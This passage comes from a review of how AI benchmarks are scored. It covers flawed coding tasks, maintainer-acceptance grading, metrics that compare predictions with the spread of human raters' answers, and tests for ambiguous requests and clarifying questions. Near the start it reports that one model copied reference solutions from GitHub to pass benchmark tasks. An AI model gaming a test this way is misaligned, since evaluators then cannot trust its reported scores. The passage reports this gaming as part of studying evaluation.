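If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Even if it solved every sound task, about 75 of its 587 passes came from broken tasks, or about a third of all the broken ones. Lenient tests explain only some of these passes. The engineers counted 482 sound tasks, which leaves at least 105 passes on broken ones. For 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, the problem the engineers chose most often was lenient tests. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with some other main flaw, where the model presumably guessed, inferred or had already learned what the tests required.

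An agent with internet access can also look up the answer. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

### When the surrounding code settles the matter

An incomplete description isn't always unfair, because a programmer can often find the missing part in the code. If an issue doesn't say which kind of error a function should raise, but every similar function in the project raises the same kind, a model that picks another has made a mistake. OpenAI therefore gave its investigating agents access to each project, so they could tell such ambiguity from true underspecification, where neither the description nor the code contains the answer. The name `get_annotation` is an example of true underspecification. Aggarwal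 and Hu's judges saw only the description and the tests, so they may have flagged some details that the code would have settled.

Sometimes the existing code resolves an ambiguity in the request, but the hidden test requires a different answer. Django users reported a crash when someone entered an enormous year in a date field. The issue doesn't specify what the field should return instead. For other invalid dates, the field already returned whatever the person had typed, so a careful developer might well do the same here, but the test accepts only "0-0-0".

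One way to check a task description is to have another person solve the task from it alone. Dan and colleagues, mostly at Scale AI, used this check to repair SWE-Bench Pro. When the tests required something the description left out, engineers added it to the description and left the tests unchanged. A second engineer, who had seen neither the old description nor the reference solution, then had to write a patch that passed. One task was to list the applications installed on a Mac, using the folder's name if an application's own name was unreadable. Agents reported "Sample.app", as a fair reading of the instructions implied, but the test required "Sample". After the engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems they ran on the task succeeded, where none had before.

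Dan and colleagues repaired 119 tasks with unstated requirements and dropped 22, mainly because stating the requirement would have given away the solution. They also fixed many faults in the grading software and dropped 67 tasks for other reasons. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. This score may partly reflect memorised solutions rather than skill, but many of the earlier failures were evidently caused by faults in the tasks or the grading software.

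The repairs also made the benchmark less like ordinary work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that adding requirements reduces ambiguity but changes the task. A person who reports a bug rarely lists the exact strings the fix should produce, and a benchmark that always includes them can't test whether a model would work out what the person wanted.

### Grading by whether a maintainer would accept the change

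*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built around incomplete requests. More than 20 experienced developers wrote tasks with short descriptions for projects they maintain, and set out what a patch would need for them to accept it into the project. Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that misses any of these scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Ordinary tests check some criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability. For complex tasks, a language model can also adapt the tests to the names and wording in the patch, so a correct solution need not fail because it uses a different function name.

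Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (27 October 2026) has 43% more blockers than the earlier version and puts more weight on thoroughness, which means doing what a model should infer is needed from the request and the code. For example, if someone reports a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the model should fix both. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally adopted, often because reviewers found cases that the original change overlooked. A benchmark that used the original changes as its standard would miss the same cases.

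Like the sympy tests, the thoroughness criteria cover problems that the description left out. The supposed difference is that a good programmer would find the second bug by reading the code. But the benchmark also penalises patches that change more than they need to, so someone has to decide which extra changes a thorough fix requires.

One task in the first version was to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning message in a program. When a message had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. The program behaves the same either way, but the patch failed a blocker that required the function to handle the whole message. Lu and colleagues argue that the model's code would break if somebody later changed where warnings go. That is a good reason to prefer using the function for the whole message,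 though another maintainer might have merged the patch and tidied it up later.

METR measured how much maintainers' judgements vary. Four maintainers reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without being told who had written them, and accepted only 68%. They also reviewed AI-written patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR estimated that they would have rejected about half of these. The maintainers lacked some of their usual automated checks, and standards may have changed since the original decisions, but whether a patch is accepted seems to depend partly on who reviews it and when.

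FrontierCode's maintainers write their criteria down in advance, and each has to write a different valid solution to check that the criteria aren't too rigid. Lu and colleagues still describe designing such criteria as inherently subjective. When they launched the benchmark, they had no plans to publish the tasks, because models might memorise them. This prevents outsiders from checking, as they did with SWE-bench, whether a model could reasonably have inferred what the maintainer wanted.

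## Scoring a model against the spread of human answers

A coding benchmark has to pass or fail each patch, so it usually grades against one reading of the request. A benchmark of labels such as "toxic" can instead keep the raters' disagreement in its answer key and test whether a model predicts it. Each item in the key has a soft label, which is the share of raters who gave each answer. If 60 of 100 raters call a comment toxic, the model has to predict a soft label of 60% "toxic" and 40% "not toxic".

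### Measuring how far off a prediction is

Let *p* be the share of raters who chose an answer, *q* the share the model predicted, and Σ a sum over all possible answers. Researchers commonly use these measures, and a lower score is better on each:

- Manhattan distance is Σ|*p* − *q*|. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no overlap.
- Cross-entropy is −Σ *p* ln *q*. It grows quickly when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose.
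- Jensen–Shannon divergence is ½Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*), where *m* is halfway between *p* and *q*. It runs from 0 to 1, and its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which Nie and colleagues used to compare models' predictions with the human answers.

For the comment that raters split 60 to 40, three possible predictions score as follows:

| Prediction (toxic–not toxic) | Majority scoring | Manhattan | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon |
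| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100–0 | Right | 0.8 | Infinite | 0.236 |
| 55–45 | Right | 0.1 | 0.678 | 0.002 |
| 45–55 | Wrong | 0.3 | 0.718 | 0.016 |

When raters split 60–40 between two interpretations, majority scoring gives a model the same credit for predicting 100–0 as for predicting 55–45, although the first prediction is 40 points from the raters' split and the second is 5. It gives no credit for predicting 45–55, which is 15 points away and therefore much closer than 100–0.

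*Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) notes that there is no agreed standard, so papers often report several measures. Cross-entropy is hard to interpret because even a perfect prediction scores 0.673 on this comment but 0 on a unanimous one. A model's average score therefore depends partly on how much people disagree about the items.

None of these measures suits a rating scale, where some wrong answers are closer than others. In one example from a sarcasm dataset, Steve says "hi!" and someone replies "hi". Four people rated the reply's sarcasm 1, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 6. A prediction that puts all the probability on 1 has a Manhattan distance of 1 from these ratings, and one that puts it all on 6 has a distance of 2, which understates how much worse the second prediction is. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) explains the Wasserstein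 distance as the least "work" needed to turn one spread into the other, where work is the share of probability moved times the distance it moves. The two predictions have Wasserstein distances of 0.75 and 4.25.

A model's confidence in its own answer does not predict how much people will disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an item with a 60% majority. A model can correctly be 100% confident about which label has the majority, but reading that 100% as a forecast of the vote would miss the 40% of annotators who disagreed.

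### Predicting each rater's answer

A soft label records how many people disagreed but not which people. Some models therefore predict each rater's answer, and adding up those predictions gives the spread.

The simplest design gives each rater a separate final layer. A shared network turns the text into a list of numbers, and each rater's layer turns those numbers into a prediction of that person's answer. Training requires a record of who gave each label and enough labels from every rater to fit their layer. The design works for a handful of people who label everything, but it works poorly for thousands of crowdworkers with a few labels each. It also can't make an individual prediction for a new rater, who has no layer.

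Rater embeddings scale better, as Xu and Jurgens explain. The model learns a short list of numbers for each rater, and one shared function combines those numbers with the text. Raters who label alike end up with similar numbers, so the model can use one person's labels to help predict another's. A new rater still has to label some items first, or the model has to rely on any available information about their demographic group.

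*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) also lets the user choose whose judgements count. The user sets the make-up of a jury, typically of twelve people, such as six women and six men. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts how toxic each would find the comment on a scale from 0 to 4, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with 100 different juries of the same make-up and takes the median of their averages. The user can also ask for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

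Jury learning needs individual labels and every rater characteristic that a user might want to select by. Gordon and colleagues had 107,620 comments with five ratings each, from 17,280 people who had reported their gender, race, politics and other details. Their model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction per comment. The standard model was much less accurate for some groups than for others, with an error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

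A version given raters' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so about two thirds of the improvement came from information about the individuals. For a new rater who has given only demographic details, the error would presumably be closer to 0.81 than to 0.61. Small groups are also a problem. The test data included only 54 Hispanic conservative men, and the interface does not allow a jury if the dataset has too few people to fill it.

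Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from sites such as Discord and Reddit to compose juries. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the pool that had labelled the data, and they changed an average of 13.6% of the standard model's decisions. The comments whose decisions changed were more divisive than the rest. These results show that the choice of jury affects decisions, but they don't show that the new decisions were better. Gordon and colleagues point out that a user can leave out the people a comment targets, and that a platform could blame the jury for its own decisions. They want organisations to publish the composition of their juries.

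### The Learning with Disagreements task

Since 2021, a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) has compared such methods on the same data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition, which used four datasets.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Items | Raters | Possible answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
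| CSC | Whether a reply is sarcastic | 7,036 | 872 | 1 to 6 |
| MultiPICo | Whether a reply is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | Yes or no |
| Par | Whether two questions mean the same | 500 | 4 | −5 to 5 |
| VariErr NLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 500 | 4 | One or more of three labels |

In one track, teams predicted the soft label of each item. The organisers scored these predictions by Wasserstein distance on the two rating-scale datasets and by Manhattan distance on the others. They dropped cross-entropy because earlier research had found that it behaves counterintuitively. In the other track, teams predicted each rater's own answer. The organisers scored these predictions by error rate or, on rating scales, by the average distance from the rater's answer as a fraction of the scale.

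Fifteen teams took part. Opt-ICL came first in both tracks. Its team trained a large language model on more than 40 datasets with a lot of disagreement, then on each competition dataset, and put as many of a rater's past labels as possible into the prompt. The team twinhter came third with a much smaller model that receives each text together with information about the rater. The baseline always gives the most frequent answer or spread in the training data.

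| Dataset | Spread: baseline | Opt-ICL | twinhter | Individuals: baseline | Opt-ICL | twinhter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSC | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.835 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.228 |
| MultiPICo | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.447 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.319 |
| Par | 3.231 | 1.200 | 0.983 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| VariErr NLI | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.233 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

Systems predicted individuals' answers best where the same four people had labelled every item. On MultiPICo, even the winner got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the large number of raters caused the poor results. That can't be the whole explanation, because CSC had even more raters and Opt-ICL reduced the error there by a third.

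The four raters of Par and VariErr NLI also explained their labels in writing, and the three systems that best predicted individual answers used these explanations. An explanation can reveal its label, so the gain from using them may not carry over to items without explanations.

All the best systems used information about the raters. For Opt-ICL, a rater's past labels helped a lot and demographic details hardly at all, though another team found nationality and ethnicity useful. The three leading teams first predicted each rater's answers, then derived the spread from those predictions. The organisers take this as a sign that understanding raters' behaviour improves predictions generally. They still think the field needs to consider how useful it is to model individuals or groups, and how best to score predictions on rating scales. They also acknowledge that every rater in the test data had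 appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well any system would predict a new rater's answers.

A model can predict a rater's answers without understanding how the rater interprets the text. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), by the team that came second, describes language models picking up raters' habits. Two raters in the Par dataset rarely gave a score of 0, and the models never predicted 0 for them.

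### Whether language models reproduce human disagreement

Collecting many human ratings is expensive, so it would help if a language model could estimate the spread of human answers without them. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, using 2,000 Reddit comments that people had sorted into 28 categories of emotion. They asked four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, for the emotion in each comment 40 times and treated the answers as a spread.

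The language models' answers had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.45 to 0.59 from the human answers, compared with 0.30 for a small model trained on the same kind of labels. Their answers varied only slightly more where people were more divided (a correlation of 0.20 to 0.24, against 0.47 for the trained model). They also did worse than the trained model on comments where all the raters agreed, with a divergence of at least 0.31 compared with 0.10, so much of the gap came from labelling emotions differently and not only from misjudging how much people disagree. Each comment had just three to five raters, so even a perfect forecast would have differed somewhat from their answers.

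Asking a model the same question repeatedly may be a poor way to find out what it knows about human disagreement. Ni and colleagues compared this method with asking the model directly what percentage of people would choose a label. On items where raters had split, asking directly gave better results in 98% of the comparisons.

They also found that models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as DeepSeek-R1, did worse on these split items than ordinary chat models built on the same base, winning only 18% of the comparisons. In a small sample of cases where the two kinds of model differed, the reasoning models' outputs usually treated the guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat models' outputs accounted for people's different backgrounds. Step-by-step reasoning improved the chat models' predictions, so the cause is more likely the training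 on single correct answers than the reasoning itself.

However, the scores on split items should be compared with those of a model that always answers "50%", which Ni and colleagues don't do. They chose items on which between a third and a half of the raters were in the minority, so such a model would never be off by more than 17 percentage points. The language models, averaged over sizes, were off by 19 to 29 points. Two small models trained on thousands of human labels did better, with errors of 9 to 19 points on four of the five datasets, but they could have achieved much of that improvement by staying close to 50%.

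Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites research that found that the spread of model answers partly matched the spread of human answers, and that the match varied by model. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that when models doing content moderation chose a label that no human rater had chosen, larger models were more confident in it than smaller ones.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic. It argues that language models can predict a group's overall opinion better than human raters can, even raters from that group, partly because individual answers vary a lot around the group's average. This doesn't contradict the poor results on spread, because a model can estimate the average well without knowing how the answers are distributed. If a group's average toxicity rating is 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, everyone may have chosen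 2, or half may have chosen 0 and half 4.

### Whether the errors fall on unusual votes

Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, address hedging in a task that depends heavily on interpretation. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated part. In one tweet, the writer refuses a COVID vaccine because they want to have babies some day, and the reader has to supply the claim that the vaccine causes infertility. Five people judged whether each of 1,482 tweets contained an enthymeme.

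A model trained on the vote shares looked reasonable when scored against the majority label, but its average probability for tweets barely changed whether they had two, three, four or five votes for an enthymeme, staying between 0.5 and 0.62. Pastor and Oostdijk note that such a model gets low Manhattan distances on contested tweets just because the true shares are near 0.5. So they also measure whether a model is most uncertain about the tweets that divided people, and whether its probabilities match the votes overall.

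They then trained a model called betabin to predict both which way readers lean and how certain that prediction is. This separates tweets where the model predicts a split from tweets where its prediction is uncertain. Its score against the majority label was practically unchanged (0.675 compared with 0.671), but its Manhattan distance fell from 0.323 to 0.282 and its calibration error from 0.114 to 0.017.

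Their new metric looks at individual votes. It compares two numbers for each one:

- The model's surprise is |*v* − *p*|, where *v* is 1 for a vote that the tweet contains an enthymeme and 0 for a vote that it doesn't, and *p* is the model's probability.
- The vote's deviation is 1 minus the probability that this rater would vote this way, given how the other four voted. The probability comes from the rater's votes on other tweets.

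The score is the rank correlation between surprise and deviation across all votes. It is high if the model's largest errors are on votes that were unusual for the people who cast them.

Suppose a model gives a tweet a 0.2 probability of containing an enthymeme, and one rater votes that it does while four vote that it doesn't. The surprise at the lone vote is 0.8, whoever cast it. But raters differ in how often they dissent. When the other four raters agreed, one rater voted against them 16.5% of the time and another only 1.4%. Based on these rates, the deviation would be about 0.84 for the first rater and 0.99 for the second. A lone vote from the second rater may be a slip, but a model that keeps missing the first rater's votes is probably failing to capture a stable view.

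Betabin scored 0.239, the model trained on vote shares 0.205, and one trained on majority labels 0.112, all weak correlations. The metric also partly rewards confident agreement with the majority, since lone votes tend to be both surprising to the model and unusual for the rater. Pastor and Oostdijk caution that a regular habit only suggests a stable perspective. A rater who has misunderstood the guidelines will also dissent regularly, and a careful rater may have a good reason for a rare dissent.

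### Problems with treating the spread as the target

A spread from a few raters is uncertain. If 60% of all potential raters would call a comment toxic, five chosen at random will split exactly three to two in favor of toxic only 35% of the time. A model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split will have an average Manhattan distance of 0.33 from the answers of five raters. With 100 raters, the average distance is about 0.08. Most items in the LeWiDi data had about four or five raters, so some of the winning systems' error was unavoidable.

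With few raters, Manhattan distance can even favour a worse prediction. Suppose 90% of people would call a comment toxic, and five of them rate it. The correct prediction, 90–10, has an expected distance of 0.24, but 100–0 has one of 0.20, because the five will usually be unanimous. The soft Brier score, which *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports alongside Manhattan distance, avoids this by squaring the differences before adding them up. If *p* is now the share among all potential raters and *n* the number who rate the item, the expected score for two possible answers is

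2[(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

The last term is the noise from having few raters. It doesn't depend on the model's prediction, so on average it makes every model look worse by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

Collecting more ratings per item would help, but 10,000 ratings will cover either 2,000 items five times or 100 items 100 times. Many items with a few ratings each may be enough to rank models on the soft Brier score. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result that, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, a large enough budget can be better spent on new items than on relabelling old ones. Measuring how divided people are over a single comment still requires many ratings of that comment.

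Collecting more ratings from the same pool of people won't correct for who is in it. Fleisig and colleagues point out that US workers on Mechanical Turk, a popular site for labeling jobs, are disproportionately white and young, and that projects often set no limit on how many items one person can label. A few prolific workers can therefore dominate a dataset. The wording of the task also affects the answers. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study in which people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibits. A soft label is therefore the spread of answers that a particular group gave to a particular question. Jury learning can rebalance the group, but only with people who are already in the dataset.

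The spread also mixes mistakes with interpretations. If six of ten raters vote "toxic" and one of them does so by mistake, their real views split five to five, but a model that predicts 50–50 has a Manhattan distance of 0.2 from the recorded votes. The LeWiDi organisers used the VariErr NLI labels from before the raters reviewed their own reasons, so a system could earn credit for predicting labels that the raters later withdrew, which Weber-Genzel and colleagues had counted as errors. Scoring against the labels that the raters kept after the review would fix this, but it would require a second round of work. Repeated ratings of the same item can also be used to estimate how often people make mistakes, and *The Disagreement Deconvolution* used such an estimate to adjust the vote shares.

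A model may match the percentages perfectly but still not distinguish the readings behind them. A 60–40 split over "You people are unbelievable" could come from two readings of the comment or from different standards of toxicity, and a model might predict 60–40 in either case because short, angry-looking comments usually get about that split. One way to check is to add the thread to the input. If the thread shows that the comment was thanking volunteers, a model that distinguishes the two readings should shift sharply towards "not toxic". Kang and Mussmann raise a separate objection, that soft metrics measure whether the model's spread matches the human one rather than whether its decisions are good.

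Explanations can show which interpretations led people to choose different labels, especially when the people who chose the labels also wrote the explanations. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) contrasts two datasets whose labels and explanations were collected together, LiveNLI and VariErr NLI, with the older e-SNLI, whose explanations were written later by different people. Someone explaining another person's label may give a reason that person didn't have.

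Researchers have since sorted 1,799 of the VariErr NLI explanations into eight categories, according to *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026). A benchmark could use data like these to test whether a model can identify the readings of an item and the share of people who hold each. One LeWiDi team came close to this by having a language model write 128 explanations for each pair of sentences, grouping those that implied one another, and using the variety of the groups to predict the spread. The system tied for first place on VariErr NLI, but the competition scored only its percentages, so nobody checked whether its explanations matched the raters'.

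## Scoring systems that state their interpretation or ask for one

A model can predict a 60–40 split without recognising the two readings behind it. For questions with definite answers, a benchmark can test this recognition directly by requiring the model to state how it understood the question. The answer key lists an answer for each reading.

### Credit for each reading

AmbigQA, which Min and colleagues built from Google queries, requires a model to return a list of pairs, each consisting of an answer and a rewritten question that has only that answer. For a query about when the first Harry Potter film came out, the answer key matches 4 November 2001 to a question about the premiere at the Odeon Leicester Square, and 16 November to a question about the release in cinemas.

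Each pair *i* that the model returns gets a correctness score:

*c*ᵢ = the highest value, over all pairs *j* in the key, of match(*i*, *j*) × *f*(*i*, *j*)

The match is 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 otherwise, and *f* measures how similar the two rewritten questions are, from 0 to 1. If the model returns *m* pairs and the key contains *n*, then

precision = Σ*c*ᵢ / *m*, recall = Σ*c*ᵢ / *n*, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

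The simplest version ignores the rewritten questions by setting *f* to 1. The Harry Potter query then gives these scores:

| Dates returned | Precision | Recall | F1 | Score if the key lists only 16 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 November | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4 November | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | Depends on the grader |
| Both and a wrong date | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | Depends on the grader |

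A stricter version sets *f* by comparing only the words that each rewrite adds or removes. Suppose the question is "Who made the play the crucible?" and the key changes "made" to "wrote". A model that instead adds "in 2012" gets no credit, although most of its sentence matches the key.

The answer key can still be incomplete, and a model loses precision when it gives a valid reading that the workers missed. Before the final check, two workers' answer lists had an F1 of only 60.8 out of 100 when compared with each other.

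*CONDAMBIGQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) attaches a condition to each answer, a circumstance that must hold for the answer to be correct, instead of rewriting the question. Its example is "Who was the king of England in 1688?", with James II as the answer for the period before the Glorious Revolution and William III for the period after it. Conditions are hard to state well, even in this example. William accepted the crown in February 1689, which counts as 1688 only in the English calendar of the time, in which the year began in March.

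The first version of the dataset has 200 questions. GPT-4o drafted the conditions and answers from Wikipedia passages, and people corrected the drafts. This took 5–7 minutes per question instead of up to 20. Models that worked out the conditions before answering did 20% better, and giving them the conditions added another 5%. GPT-4o was among the strongest models, but it had also helped write the answer key.

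### Database questions with one query per reading

Databases suit this kind of test because a computer can check the answers. Text-to-SQL systems turn a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. A grader can then run the query and compare the result with the correct one.

In 2024, Saparina and Lapata published AMBROSIA, a benchmark of 1,277 ambiguous questions with a database query for each reading. "Show the writers and editors on a work-for-hire" could mean all the writers or only those with that kind of contract. "What activities does each gym offer?" could ask for a separate list for each gym or for the activities that all the gyms share. Each reading also comes with an unambiguous version of the question, so researchers can check whether a model that missed a reading could have written the query for it.

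The best model in 2024, Llama 3-70B, recalled 31% of the queries for ambiguous questions and up to 66% of those for unambiguous ones. It found every reading for less than 2% of ambiguous questions. On questions like the one about writers and editors, it applied the contract to both groups in about 98% of the cases where it found a valid reading.

Models still tend to return one reading of an ambiguous question. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on AMBROSIA. Even when a model answered every unambiguous version of a question correctly, it returned all readings of the ambiguous version only 12–28% of the time.

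Xu and colleagues also built 204 sets of three requests that differ in a single phrase. One set concerns the "average rental price per day" of films. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the average of the two daily prices is $2.00, but the average price divided by the average duration is $1.50. One request specifies the first calculation, another specifies the second, and the third leaves the choice open. The researchers prompted the models to include SQL for any other reading that the request supported.

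The models answered 80–98% of the specific requests correctly. When a model had answered both specific requests in a set correctly, it did not always return both calculations for the open request. Sonnet 5.5 returned both 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. The models could therefore compute most of the readings they left out.

A benchmark that accepts only one answer per question can mark a system wrong for choosing another valid reading. BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL test, accepts one hero as the answer to "Who is the tallest superhero?", although two are tied in its database. Xu and colleagues selected 79 BIRD questions that each had two valid readings with different answers. Accepting either answer raised the four models' accuracy on these questions from 25% to 57%. Overall scores would change much less, because the answer depends on the reading for only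 about a tenth of BIRD's development questions.

### Training models to list readings

If models can compute readings that they don't report, training might teach them to report more. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained Qwen3 4B, a small model, to list up to five readings with an answer for each. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and learns from the reward each one earns. The reward depends on the question:

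- For an ambiguous question, it is recall, the share of the correct answers that the model found.
- For an unambiguous question, it is precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct.

Suppose the model gives three answers. If the question has two correct answers and both are on the list, the reward is 1. If the question has only one correct answer, the reward is 1/3. Extra answers therefore don't lower the reward on ambiguous questions, so the model learns to leave them out only from the unambiguous questions, which made up a quarter of the training examples. The method needs several correct answers per ambiguous question but no written interpretations, so it could use the answers of raters who disagreed.

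The trained model found every reading for 74.1% of AMBROSIA's ambiguous test questions. A model from the same family with almost 60 times as many parameters did so for 18.3% when the researchers only prompted it to list readings. On AmbiQT, a database benchmark that neither model had trained on, the trained model scored 49.1% and the larger one 38.2%. People who checked a sample of the trained model's readings judged 90–92% of them compatible with the answers paired with them, even though the training reward was not based on the readings.

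The results were worse on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions from conversations about a text. The trained model found all the answers to 61.0% of the ambiguous questions, but only 40.7% of its answers to unambiguous ones were correct. That figure was 40.6% before training, so training neither caused nor fixed the problem of surplus answers. Saparina and Lapata argue that, where safety matters, giving extra plausible readings is better than silently committing to a wrong one.

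### Whether this scoring rewards hedging

A model that lists every conceivable reading will usually include the right one, so a benchmark that measured only recall would reward hedging. F1 also rewards hedging if every question is ambiguous. Suppose a system always answers correctly under the readings it chooses, and can always produce a second reading, valid or not. On a question with two valid readings, its F1 is 0.67 if it gives one and 1 if it gives both. On an unambiguous question, its F1 is 1 if it gives one reading and 0.67 if it gives two.

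Saparina and Lapata tested their model on 131 ambiguous and 309 unambiguous questions from AMBROSIA. If every ambiguous question had two readings, this imaginary system would average 0.90 by always giving one reading and 0.77 by always giving two. To average 1, it would have to distinguish the ambiguous questions from the unambiguous ones.

Closely matched questions make shortcuts less effective. In each set that Xu and colleagues built, two of the three requests for an average specify the calculation, so a model can't do well by treating every request as ambiguous. The models hedged too little on this test rather than too much. When a request specified the calculation, no model offered the other one as an alternative, and each model described the choice as open at most once in 204 responses.

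Measures differ in how heavily they penalize extra readings. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the model that Saparina and Lapata trained with its own system, AIR. In AIR, one agent proposes a reading and another looks for a different one. The system keeps both only if their queries return different results. On the 440 AMBROSIA questions, the trained model had the higher F1, 0.79 compared with 0.73. But it returned more distinct results than there were valid readings on 76% of the questions, compared with 33% for AIR. When only exactly the right set of results counted as correct, the trained model got 20% of the questions right and AIR got 49%. The paper's F1 gives partial credit for results that overlap with a correct one, so it probably penalizes extra readings only lightly.

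The strict measure isn't always better. Yin and colleagues point out that a missed ambiguity can give the user a wrong answer without warning, while a false alarm adds one exchange. Someone choosing a system for medical records might reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid a few wrong answers.

The unambiguous questions also have to be labelled correctly. If a question is labelled ambiguous only because it has several compatible answers, a model scores higher by presenting those answers as alternatives. Lee and colleagues warn that the same mistake leads systems to ask users needless questions.

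### Asking the user

An ordinary answer key gives no credit to a system that asks which reading the user means, so such systems need a different test. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides reference questions for 5,653 ambiguous items from AmbigQA. For example, when a user asks who *Catch Me If You Can* is based on, the system should ask whether they mean the 2002 film, the book or the musical. The scoring pairs each option the system offers with at most one option in the reference question, then computes precision and recall from how closely they match. A further test checks the system's answer for each option.

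For each of 100 items, the researchers also asked three people whether they would rather answer such a question or see all the answers at once. The majority preferred the question for 59 items and the list for 33. All three chose the list only for items with three or fewer readings, presumably because longer lists take more effort to read.

A well-worded question can still waste the user's time. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, therefore score the whole conversation. A simulated user has a hidden intention and replies to whatever the tested model asks, for up to five questions. The score is

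reward = success − cost − penalties

Success is 1 if the model's final answer fits the hidden intention and 0 otherwise. A deduction grows with the amount of text the model produces. Penalties apply, for example, to questions that don't help separate the possible intentions or that come after the user's meaning is clear.

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 79.3% and 79.5% of conversations. But GPT-4.1 asked an average of 1.2 questions and received a reward of 0.66, while Scout asked 2.1 and received 0.44. The size of this gap in reward depends on how heavily the benchmark penalizes length and unhelpful questions. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that extra confirmation may be worthwhile when the stakes are high.

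Ta and colleagues also compared each model with a reference strategy, on a scale where 0 means as good as the reference and 1 means no better than answering immediately. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.56. The simulated users in these tests were cooperative. When the users gave vague replies instead, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked almost twice as many questions, and its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. They kept only items that are visibly ambiguous from the question, so their results don't cover cases like the Harry Potter query, where the second date appears only after a search.

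*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the conditions from CondAmbigQA as a simulated user's hidden intentions. The user judges whether the answer fits the intended condition. If it doesn't, the user can send a one-sentence correction that doesn't reveal the answer.

Models seldom ask for clarification on their own. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave AmbigQA questions to ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified more than half of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When told to answer the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The instruction to answer must account for some of this. In programming, where a wrong guess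 can waste more work, *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that nearly all models asked fewer questions than the tasks required. Letting them reason first improved their code but did not make them ask more.

Answering each reading of a request can save the user a reply. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, a system that did this needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than one that first asked which reading the user meant. Their requests had two main readings, and a list of eight answers would be less convenient.

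### Giving the missing context to the grader

Many requests to chatbots have no fixed set of readings to list. A grader comparing two replies to "Is coffee good for you?" has to imagine who is asking, since a reply that praises coffee's antioxidants may be bad advice for someone with high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) gave graders this context as follow-up questions with answers, such as an answer saying that the user has high blood pressure. Language models made up the questions and answers for 1,881 requests from existing benchmark datasets. People who checked a sample judged about 76% of the questions important.

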